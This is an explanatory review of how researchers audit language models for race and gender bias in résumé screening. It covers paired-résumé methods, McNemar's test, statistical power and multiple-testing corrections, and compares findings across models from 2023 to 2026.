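*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can develop new biases through their own trial and error, as well as picking up bias from training text. Suppose a model's first successful hire happens to come from one group. If the model keeps choosing people from that group, there may never be evidence that others would have done just as well.

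### Encoding, voicing and deciding

People often confuse three claims about language models. A model encodes an association if its internal numbers link a group with a job or trait. It expresses the association if the link appears in its text. The association changes a decision if an applicant gets a different result because of it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the association | Measurements of its internal numbers, compared with what chance would produce | Men's names are closer to career words in GloVe |
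| The model voices the association | A pattern in its answers across many prompts, with varied wording and word order | A model writes "Julia" next to wedding words |
| The association changes a decision | A realistic task in which only the group signal changes, and evidence that the association caused the difference | A model rejects an engineer because it links engineering with men |

*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), a survey of the field, similarly sorts tests into word association, text generation and decision-making. But the type of task does not determine which claim a result supports. Bai and colleagues' word association task examines only what a model writes, so it is evidence of the stereotypes a model voices. They had no access to GPT-4's internal numbers, so they compared the task's results with associations in OpenAI's embedding models and found only a moderate match.

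It is hard to establish that a particular association in a language model causes biased hiring decisions. A paired-résumé audit can show that a woman's name changes the result, but not why. To test whether the association is responsible, researchers could alter it inside the model and see whether the decisions change.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the Caliskan paper, shows how easily claims about word associations can be confused with claims about hiring. It examined names from a well-known experiment in which employers had called back more applicants with white-sounding names. It found that these names were closer to pleasant words in a word embedding and described them as "more likely" to "be invited for interviews". The researchers had assumed that closeness to pleasant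 words could stand in for an invitation, although the embedding made no hiring decisions.

A model can also learn about a stereotype without acting on it. Bai and colleagues argue that a model with no stereotypical associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. But GPT-4's results on the indirect tests suggest that a model can give polite answers and still make unfair decisions.

### When the job ad changes the score

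Most tests vary the applicant. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, also varied the wording of the job ad. They tested six small models that anyone can download and run. Each model acted as a recruiter and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate.

Researchers wrote 20 ads in "agentic" language, with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 in "communal" language, with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 6.72 for the agentic ads and 7.53 for the communal ones. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The job titles differed too, but the gap for women remained when the researchers hid the titles.

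Women scored 0.42 points higher than men on the communal ads, while men and women differed by only 0.13 points on the agentic ads. Most of the contrast that Kitahara and Yamaguchi call a penalty for women in agentic ads therefore comes from the communal ads. Without a set of neutral ads, it is hard to tell whether agentic wording lowered women's scores or communal wording raised them. Either way, the models steered women towards jobs described in stereotypically feminine terms.

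To study race, the researchers wrote two versions of each of 20 job ads. One version used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be code for excluding people.

| Candidate's race or ethnicity | Average score, inclusive ad | Average score, "cultural fit" ad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
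| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Black candidates' scores fell the most between the two versions, but white candidates had the lowest average in both. The "cultural fit" wording mostly removed an advantage that minority candidates had with the inclusive ads. That advantage may not reflect a stereotype, since some of those ads explicitly encouraged minority candidates. Mistral was an exception, scoring minority candidates 1.27 points below white ones with the "cultural fit" ads.

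The researchers also ran the association test on the gender ads. The agentic ads were closer to male words, with *d* between 1.01 and 1.45. But these numbers came from two separate embedding models, so they don't show what the six recruiter models had encoded or why their scores changed.

The prompt gave only the candidate's sex or race and said that the person was looking for new opportunities. Without résumés, the models had no qualifications to weigh, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi say the effects are likely to be larger than they would be with full résumés.

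## How does a paired-résumé audit detect bias?

A paired-résumé audit tests whether a stereotype changes who gets an interview by varying only the applicant's apparent group. Economists developed the method to study human employers, and researchers now use it on language models with few changes.

### Field experiments on employers

Early studies of hiring discrimination sent pairs of actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to real job interviews. Two actors are never quite alike, and they knew the purpose of the study, which could have affected their behavior. Written applications avoid both problems.

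For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to just over 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. Most ads received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. The researchers randomly chose one stronger and one weaker résumé to carry distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh. The phone numbers on the résumés led to voicemail boxes, where the researchers counted the invitations to interview.

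Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name helped about as much as eight more years of work experience. Because the names were assigned to the résumés at random, differences in qualifications are not a plausible explanation for the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white applicants, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black applicants.

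Most individual employers showed no racial difference in callbacks. For 83% of the ads, nobody got a callback, and for another 5%, equal numbers of Black and white applicants did. White applicants got more callbacks for 8.4% of the ads, and Black applicants got more for 3.5%. The evidence of bias is the gap between those last two figures.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger experiment, which began in 2019. The researchers sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each with one Black and one white name, and the researchers recorded whether the employer contacted the applicant within 30 days.

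| Experiment | White names | Black names | Callback gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 |

The second experiment provides very strong evidence that employers treated the two groups differently, even though its impact ratio is well above the 0.8 warning threshold.

The average also hides large differences between firms. The most discriminatory fifth of the firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

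### Was the gap 2.1 points or 1.6?

Some later accounts put the racial gap in the second experiment at 1.6 points. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe this as the gap within employers, after adjusting for employer and occupation. But the average gap in Kline and colleagues' published paper is 2.1 points, and adjusting for employer should barely change it, because each firm received almost equal numbers of Black and white applications. When they separated the effects of firms and job titles, the average gap was still 1.96 points.

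Several other figures in the paper are close to 1.6. One is the gap for male applicants under 40 in the first wave of the experiment with no associate degree, clubs or pronouns on their résumés (1.60 points). Another, in the online appendix, is the average firm's gap in a statistical model that allows some firms to favour Black applicants (1.64 points). A third measures how much the gap varies from firm to firm, not its size.

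It is unclear which of these, if any, Gao and colleagues used. The choice affects their conclusion that the 2.12-point gap they found in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model from 2023, exceeds the gap among human employers. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is practically the same as the 2.1-point average.

### Running the test on a language model

Researchers first choose the jobs. Gao and colleagues drew 6,007 real postings for entry-level jobs from a commercial database, matching the mix of firms in the human experiment. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used ten occupations, ranging from mechanical engineer (8.5% women in the United States) to administrative assistant (92.5%). A wide range in the share of women lets researchers check whether women lose points mainly in male-dominated jobs.

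Auditors then build matched résumés. Gao and colleagues created four pairs of profiles for each posting, using schools and past employers that suited the area and industry. Armstrong and colleagues edited real sample résumés, removed locations and signs of ethnicity, and asked a university careers service to check that each one was realistic for its occupation.

With a language model, the two résumés in a pair can be identical apart from the name. An employer would notice two copies of the same résumé, so the field experiments used different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. A model that receives each application in a separate conversation can't compare the two.

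If the content of the résumés doesn't match, the results can look like bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes such a case in one part of its own audit, where Black names had an apparent penalty of 0.32. Those names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the penalty fell to 0.01.

The names must be reliably associated with a group. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to find names that were much more common among either Black or white babies, then asked 30 people in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as distinctively Black, although the records showed that they were. From a published list of tested names, Armstrong and colleagues chose ones that people considered about equally likely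 to be working class or middle class, and unlikely to belong to immigrants.

Researchers then keep the prompt the same for every applicant, so that a change in wording cannot explain a difference between them. Gao and colleagues told each model that it was a hiring manager and asked it to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. Armstrong and colleagues used three prompts, asking for an overall rating, the likelihood of an interview and the likelihood of hiring. They ran each test 50 times because a model can give different answers to the same question. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that this can happen even at a temperature of zero.

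Finally, a program collects the decisions and compares them within each pair. Gao and colleagues excluded answers that contained neither "yes" nor "no". If a model gave such answers more often for one group, excluding them could hide a bias, so it helps to report how many were excluded.

### The callback gap and McNemar's test

Gao and colleagues calculate the callback gap by subtracting the callback rate for Black-named applicants from the rate for white-named applicants, so a positive gap means white-named applicants had the higher rate. GPT-3.5-turbo made the following decisions.

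| Decision | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the white-named applicant advanced | 953 |
| Only the Black-named applicant advanced | 443 |
| Both advanced, or neither did | 22,628 |
| Total | 24,024 |

If both applicants in a pair advance, each group's total rises by one. If neither advances, neither total changes. These pairs therefore cancel out when researchers subtract one rate from the other, and the gap comes entirely from the other 1,396 pairs:

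callback gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

Pairs with equal decisions still count towards the total. If the researchers had tested ten times as many pairs and found the same 953 and 443, the gap would have been only 0.21 points.

McNemar's test shows whether the imbalance between 953 and 443 could be due to luck. If the names made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, with about 698 going each way. Luck would usually shift that number by no more than 37 or so, but the actual count is 255 higher. The test statistic is:

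χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 510² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Here *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant advanced, and *c* is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did. If names had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it. Their result is 185.6.

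The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias. Pairs with equal decisions don't affect it, so it would still be 186 in the imaginary audit with ten times as many pairs and a gap of 0.21 points.

A gap of 2.12 points looks larger in rejection rates than in advancement rates. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 91% of all applicants, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, close to parity. But it rejected roughly 10% of the Black-named applicants and 8% of the white-named ones, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

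Names may affect a model's decisions even when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model in the same audit, made different decisions in 2,803 pairs, about twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. It favoured the white name in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black name in 1,421, an almost even split. Some of these differences may be random variation in the model's answers. The model may also have favoured white names for some jobs and Black names for others.

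### Why researchers group the pairs by job

The coin-toss calculation treats every pair as separate evidence, but Gao and colleagues used each posting for four pairs. If a model favours white applicants for one bank job, it may do so in all four pairs, and counting these as four independent findings would overstate the evidence. In the extreme case, where the four pairs always had the same result, the 24,024 pairs would provide only as much evidence as 6,006 independent pairs, and the true margin of error would be twice the calculated one.

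Clustered errors allow for this. Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 postings at random from the 6,006 in their final sample, allowing repeats and keeping each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the gaps ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

Ignoring the grouping would give nearly the same range, so the four pairs must have behaved almost independently in this case, but researchers can't assume that in advance.

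Reusing the same names causes a similar problem. If a few unusual names produced most of a gap, the gap might not appear in an audit that used other names. Vohra and Ravikiran accounted for differences between names in their statistical model and repeated the analysis leaving out one name at a time. The range that Gao and colleagues report accounts for the choice of postings but not the choice of names.

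### What else a name reveals

A name can suggest a person's social class as well as their race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using birth records that included the mother's education. Among girls with the names used in the experiment, 91.7% of the white girls and 61.0% of the Black girls had mothers who had finished high school. Among all girls born in the state, the figures were 83.9% and 70.2%, so the chosen names exaggerated the class difference.

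If class explained the callback gap, names linked with better-educated mothers should have done better within each group. They did slightly worse, though this could easily be due to chance. Kline and colleagues, who used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, also found no significant differences between names within a group. These results suggest that employers were mainly reacting to race, but they can't rule out a class signal that all the Black names share.

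Names also suggest age. The names in both field experiments came from people born between 1974 and 1979, who are now around 50, and Gao and colleagues reused those names for entry-level jobs. They gave both applicants in a pair the same age, which limits the problem, but a name can still seem old-fashioned for a 22-year-old.

A name may also be too weak a signal of race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well each model recognised the race each name was meant to convey, and they acknowledge that a small gap could mean a model missed the cue. The results may not apply to the many Black Americans who don't have distinctively Black names.

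### From test résumés to real hiring

Test applications are usually simpler than real ones. Gao and colleagues gave the models a short structured profile and described each vacancy only by its employer, title, location and date. Without a list of requirements, a model has little basis for rejecting anyone, which may be why GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only for someone near the cut-off. An employer that interviews five people out of 250 has a much higher cut-off, so the gap between groups could be larger or smaller than in the test.

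Because the two résumés match, a paired audit also misses the effects of neutral-looking rules, such as the filter on employment gaps.

Testing a model on its own also differs from testing the product an employer buys, which may hide names, use a different prompt, combine several scores or leave the decision to a recruiter. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results don't certify any deployed system as fair or unfair.

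A field experiment tests the whole hiring process, including any software. Kline and colleagues applied through the employers' hiring websites, and 83 of the 108 firms used a platform from an outside company. The choice of platform explained little of the variation between firms in racial gaps, about 10% based on the paper's own figures. The paper states 0.1%, which appears to be a decimal error. The experiment could not show whether a person or a program had turned down a particular applicant.

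A callback is only one stage of hiring. Neither field experiment measured job offers or pay, and discrimination can also occur after the interview.

### False alarms and missed bias

An audit that tests many models is likely to produce false alarms. With the usual 5% threshold, independent tests of 14 unbiased models would have about a 51% chance of making at least one look biased. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

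0.05 / 14 ≈ 0.0036

A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if names have no effect. Two of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested had *p*-values of 0.019 and 0.041 for race. Both are below 0.05, but neither is below the corrected threshold.

With many tests, the Bonferroni correction can be so strict that it hides real effects. To identify which of the 108 firms discriminated against Black applicants, Kline and colleagues instead limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings. With a limit of 5%, they identified 23 firms, so about one of them is probably a false alarm. Vohra and Ravikiran applied a similar correction to 36 comparisons between groups, and none remained significant.

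A null result, meaning one with no significant gap, can also mislead, because the audit may have been too small to find one. A rough formula for the smallest gap that an audit is likely to detect is:

detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(share of pairs with different decisions / number of pairs)

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% threshold. The table applies when the pairs are independent and 5.8% of them get different decisions, as with GPT-3.5-turbo.

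| Number of pairs | Smallest gap the audit would probably detect |
|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 5,000 | 1.0 point |
| 24,024 | 0.4 points |

An audit with 200 pairs would usually miss a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's. If it found no gap, it would be reasonable to report finding no very large gap, but not to call the model unbiased. Kline and colleagues, for example, found an average gap between the sexes close to zero, and their data ruled out a gap of about 0.6 points or more in either direction.

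Vohra and Ravikiran checked their detection limit by adding known disparities to a set of rankings and trying to recover them. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but could not distinguish the 0.08 from zero.

They also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a size chosen in advance. They chose 0.067 rank positions, the largest penalty an earlier study found when models ranked requests for charitable aid. After collecting more data on hiring, they could rule out a penalty above 0.052 positions. For lending and medical triage, their data were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions.

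## Do language models penalise women and minority applicants?

Some do, but most of the recent chat models do not. In the best-known simulation with embedding models, white names were usually favoured over Black ones. Most audits of chat models have found a small advantage for women. Results on race are more mixed, and some audits found a penalty for Black men but not for Black women. In the largest comparison of chat models, nearly all the gaps in callback rates were about three percentage points or less.

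### Embedding models

The strongest evidence of a penalty comes from the simulated screener described earlier, which kept the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description. The study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), used 554 résumés in nine occupations, including chief executive and secondary school teacher. Each résumé appeared many times with different first names but always the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American.

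For each occupation and each of three models, the researchers tested whether one group's résumés were selected more often than chance would explain, giving 27 tests for race and 27 for sex. White names were favoured in 23 of the race tests (85.1%) and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names were favoured in 14 of the sex tests and women's names in three (11.1%). The other ten sex tests showed no significant difference.

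These percentages are shares of tests, so the 85.1% measures how often white applicants were favoured, not what share of the places they got or how large their advantage was. With this many résumés, even a slight imbalance is enough to be statistically significant. For teachers, 160 résumés were selected for each of 52 job descriptions, or 8,320 in total. If the test pooled them, a split of 51.1% to 48.9% would have been significant, which is an impact ratio of 0.96.

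The researchers also compared groups defined by both race and sex. The table shows how many tests out of 27 each group won.

| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| White women and white men | 7 | 5 | 15 |

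Black men fared worst, losing to white men in every test and to Black women in most. The overall finding against women is less secure than the finding against Black men, because women did at least as well as men within each race and fell behind only when the researchers combined the races. These results can both be true because the counts don't reflect the size of each gap and the cut-off changes when all four groups compete.

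The finding on race depends on which names the researchers chose. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, roughly matching the ratio between the two populations in the United States. When the researchers repeated the experiment with white names that were about as rare as the Black ones, Black names were favoured in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%.

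The first set of names is a better guide to what would happen in an ordinary pool of applicants, because white applicants do tend to have more common names. The second set is a better test of whether race itself made the difference, and its results suggest that the models may have been penalising unfamiliar names. Both sets have flaws. The rarer white names included Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older applicant. Some of the other names, such as May and Virginia, also refer to a month or a place, so counting how often they appear in text overstates how common they are as names.

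Résumé length also mattered. When the researchers cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, Black names ranked higher in a third of the tests, and women's names also did better. A name makes up much more of the text in a résumé this short.

Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat white and male as a general default, because the results did not follow the make-up of each occupation. The models favoured women's names for engineers, for example, though only 15% of engineers are women. The reversal with rarer names is hard to reconcile with that explanation, at least for race. All three models were also built on Mistral 7B, so they are more like versions of one system than independent pieces of evidence.

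### Early audits of chat models

The first audits of chat models concentrated on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In 2024, Bloomberg reporters had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank candidates for several jobs. According to Wilson and Caliskan's summary, Black women were the top candidate for software engineering roles in 11% of tests, and Hispanic women were twice as likely as men to come top for human resources roles. Retail was the only job in which no group was at a disadvantage. For comparison with the 11% figure, an even split would give each group 12.5% if men and women from four racial groups were competing.

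Armstrong and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 followed stereotypes. It scored women lower in occupations where most workers are men, and people of colour lower in occupations with a larger share of white workers. The differences were statistically significant but modest. When the researchers asked the model to write résumés for the same names, it gave women less experience than men. Résumés for Asian and Hispanic names often included signs of immigration, such as a foreign degree.

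In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a bias against men in how language models scored résumés. They took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, removed clues to each person's sex, and made three versions of each. One had the line "Gender: Male", one had "Gender: Female" and one had no gender line. Ten models then scored every version from 0 to 10. All ten ranked the female versions higher on average, and for seven of them the difference was significant in at least one industry. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured women in all three industries. For several models, men did worst in healthcare, where women are the majority.

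Four of the ten models had an impact ratio for men below 0.8 in at least two industries. Ratios this low can result from small score gaps, because Wang and colleagues counted whichever version scored higher as the one selected, however small the difference, and counted both if they tied. A model that always gave the woman 8 and the man 7 would have an impact ratio of zero for men.

The researchers also checked whether the models were using an applicant's sex to fill in missing information. If so, the gap should shrink as the résumé gets longer and leaves less to guess. They cut the résumés to about 10%, 40% and 60% of their content, and for eight of the ten models the gap did not change significantly. More detailed applications would probably not have removed the gap.

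The size of the gap depends on the task. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* had models choose between two equally qualified candidates, then swapped the names and asked again. All the models favoured women across 70 professions, and stating each candidate's sex on the CV made the preference stronger. When the models rated one CV at a time, women's advantage was negligible. *Fragile preferences* reports a moderate preference for women in a similar test of paired candidates, where GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time.

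In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 résumés from 24 fields, said that places were limited, and asked whether to hire the candidate. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. At that rate, if they hired 50 of every 100 men, they would hire about 57 of every 100 women. Although the paper is from 2026, it is based on a 2024 master's thesis, and the newest models it tested date from early 2024.

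That average covers very different models. The test used ordinary men's and women's names for six of the seven. Of those six, only GPT-3.5 and a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2 showed a statistically significant hiring gap under the plainest prompt. Several of the models that were more likely to hire women also suggested paying them less.

### A penalty for Black men

The clearest evidence on race and sex together comes from An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They built about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing the education, work history and skills at random from realistic distributions. They gave each résumé a random name that signalled the applicant's race and sex, then had GPT-3.5 score each one from 0 to 100.

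The table shows the scores relative to white men with similar résumés.

| | White | Black | Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Women | +0.22 | +0.38 | +0.16 |
| Women minus men | +0.22 | +0.68 | |

Being Black lowered a man's score by 0.30 and raised a woman's by 0.16, an average effect of −0.07. An audit that compared only Black and white applicants would therefore have found almost no difference, and one that compared only women and men would have missed the penalty for Black men. Researchers call such results intersectional, meaning that the effect of one trait depends on another.

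The pattern did not depend on stereotypes about particular jobs. GPT-3.5 favoured women both in occupations with many women and in those with few, and it gave Black men lower scores whether or not the occupation employed many Black workers. Adding a full job posting to the prompt changed the results little.

These average differences of less than half a point on a 100-point scale hide a few larger changes, because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. A gap of 0.30 could mean that about 6 in every 100 Black men scored five points lower and the rest lost nothing. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar white men, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

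The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 added four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, reports that all five models scored women higher and that most scored Black men lower than white men. An, Huang and colleagues report in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* that the differences in the chance of passing a cut-off were about one to three percentage points.

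In both the GPT-3.5 and embedding results, Black men did worse than white men and usually worse than Black women. But the embedding models tended to put white women ahead of Black women, while GPT-3.5 did the opposite.

### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

The paired audit by Gao and colleagues, which supplied the GPT-3.5-turbo example in the previous section, covers models from eight companies. In the table, positive gaps favour white or male applicants, and negative gaps favour Black or female applicants. An asterisk marks a gap that remains significant after correction for the number of models tested. The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.

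| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | −0.68* |
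| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that clearly favoured white or male applicants. Of the 13 newer models, seven clearly favoured Black applicants and six showed no reliable racial gap. Nine of the 12 newer models with results for sex clearly favoured women.

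Most of the gaps are small compared with the overall callback rates. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced only about a quarter of applicants. Its gap of 5.8 points means it advanced roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men, an impact ratio of about 0.79. The ratio is at least 0.9 for all the other gaps.

The averages could still hide a penalty for Black men. Gao and colleagues report only a combined racial gap for men and women, though they could have reported the two separately because both applicants in each racial pair were the same sex. If a model added two points for Black women and took one off for Black men, it would appear in the table as mildly favourable to Black applicants.

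GPT-oss-120b also advanced 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, an unexplained difference given that both halves of the audit used the same prompt and job postings. The profiles changed somewhat, because the gender test gave each one both a man's and a woman's name, but this seems unlikely to have more than tripled the callback rate. Something else may have changed between the runs, which would affect comparisons between the two tests more than the gap within either one.

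The models in the table that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since 2025 are all smaller or cheaper ones, so the audit doesn't show how those companies' most capable models behave.

### Names in a 2026 audit from India

In November 2026, Roy and colleagues found that surnames that can indicate caste had no statistically significant effect on how four language models scored or shortlisted applicants for jobs in India. They tested MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-oss-120b. They compared surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects, with other surnames. They made 80 versions of each résumé, half with men's first names and half with women's.

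Some individual scores still differed sharply. When a résumé for a mid-level IT job lacked two required qualifications, GPT-oss-120b gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, a surname from the protected group, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Nemotron had the same 23-point difference in the other direction, giving 78 to Sneha Yadav and 55 to Sneha Jha. The researchers picked out these cases afterwards, so they are not evidence of bias against either group. But a difference that large could still keep an applicant from getting an interview, even though the errors even out overall.

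A parallel test used 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three of the models showed no significant difference between any two groups, but Nemotron showed 29 such differences. For example, Nemotron gave one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. "Little or no bias" is therefore a fair summary for those three models but not for Nemotron.

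The same four models show strong stereotypes about who does which job. When the researchers asked them to invent names for doctors, the models gave women's names to less than 0.3% of orthopaedic surgeons and more than 90% of obstetricians and gynaecologists. Yet only Nemotron's résumé scores varied significantly with the applicant's name. A model may be less likely to rely on the stereotype when it has an actual résumé and a clear job description.

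Both 2026 audits included GPT-oss-120b, and their results are compatible. Gao and colleagues found no clear racial gap and a gap of 0.68 points in favour of women. Roy and colleagues used far fewer résumés, so they could easily have missed a gap of that size.

### Did later training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from the later stage of training, which teaches models to avoid offence. In their account, GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced the pro-white pattern in its training text, developers overcorrected in the next models, and better methods have since brought some models back towards neutral. The racial gap in OpenAI's models fits this account well, going from +2.12 in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026.

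Other researchers have offered similar explanations for the tilt towards women. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that a model may overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer. VoxDev suggests that developers may have overcorrected, but also that the internet text used for training may over-represent certain social views. In the second case, at least part of the tilt would predate the later training.

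The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The audit includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. That model also differs from the rest in other ways, such as advancing 91% of applicants, so the result could reflect something peculiar to it.

Other audits of GPT-3.5 disagree about which sex it favours.

| Audit | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Result for women compared with men |
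|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Advance or reject | 1.92 points less likely to advance |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Score from 1 to 100 | Lower scores in male-dominated jobs |
| Wang and colleagues | Score from 0 to 10 | Higher ranks in all three industries |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | 0.45 points higher |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Hire or not | More likely to be hired |

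OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, which may explain some of these differences. It cannot explain all of them, because Armstrong and colleagues tested the same November 2023 version as Wang and colleagues and got different results. Llama 2, also from 2023, favoured women in at least one of its versions, so models did not switch cleanly to favouring women between 2023 and 2024. The evidence for a reversal on race is less contradictory, since several audits found that GPT-3.5 disadvantaged at least some Black applicants. But most of the 2024 models in the *PNAS Nexus* study also disadvantaged Black men.

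Gao and colleagues also point out that models that favour white applicants tend to favour men, which would make sense if a single kind of training had shifted both. In their tables, the correlation is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, but about −0.1, or practically none, without GPT-3.5-turbo, so there is no sign of a common cause among the newer models. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had by far the largest gap in favour of women but no clear racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black applicants and only a small one in favour of women.

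The return towards neutral is not general either. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black applicants.

Besides the later training, the size of the models and the text they learned from changed between 2023 and 2026, among other things. That text may have included descriptions of famous hiring experiments. Gao and colleagues took the names they tested from two of these experiments, so a newer model might recognise a name like Lakisha Washington as part of a discrimination test. Nobody has shown that this happened, but an audit with less familiar names could check.

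A direct test of the training explanation would compare the same model before and after the later training stage, using the same résumés and names. This is possible with models such as Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta released both versions. If the earlier version favoured white names and the later one favoured Black names, the later training would be the likely cause. Researchers could then repeat the comparison after leaving out parts of that training to see which ones mattered.

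There is some indirect evidence that encouraging models to be fair can skew their decisions. In the study by Gerszberg and colleagues, one version of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women as men under one of the prompts intended to reduce bias. This shows what an instruction can do at the time of the decision, but not what happened in training.

### Bias in favour of a disadvantaged group

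Some people may see a small advantage for women or Black applicants as a welcome correction, since human employers have often favoured white men. An, Huang and colleagues write that a system that gives such an advantage could reduce gender bias in hiring. If an employer uses a model for one stage and prejudiced managers for the next, the two biases might partly cancel out in the overall hiring numbers.

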